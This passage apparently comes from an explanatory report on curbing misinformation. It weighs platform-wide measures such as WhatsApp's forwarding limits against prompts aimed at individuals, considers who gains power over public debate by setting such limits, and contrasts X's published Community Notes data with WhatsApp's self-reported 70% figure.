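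Measures that change a whole platform may work better than measures aimed at individuals, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. But it notes that teaching or prompting individuals interferes less with free expression and depends less on what technology companies are willing to do. Pisani and colleagues found only small effects, which suggests that relying on prompts alone would give up most of the protection.

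Whoever sets the limits also gains power over public debate. The companies that run X and WhatsApp develop AI, so they would decide how fast people could spread warnings about their own products. A government could use the same power to slow criticism of its AI contracts, or reports that an AI system had wrongly cut off people's benefits. That would weaken collective oversight even if no false belief spread.

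A fixed limit that treats every message alike, such as WhatsApp's, gives the platform's owner less discretion than a rule against false claims, because nobody has to decide what is false. The owner can still choose when to tighten the limit, so outsiders need a way to check its effects. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so Slaughter and colleagues could measure how well the notes worked without relying on the company, whereas WhatsApp's 70% figure comes only from WhatsApp.
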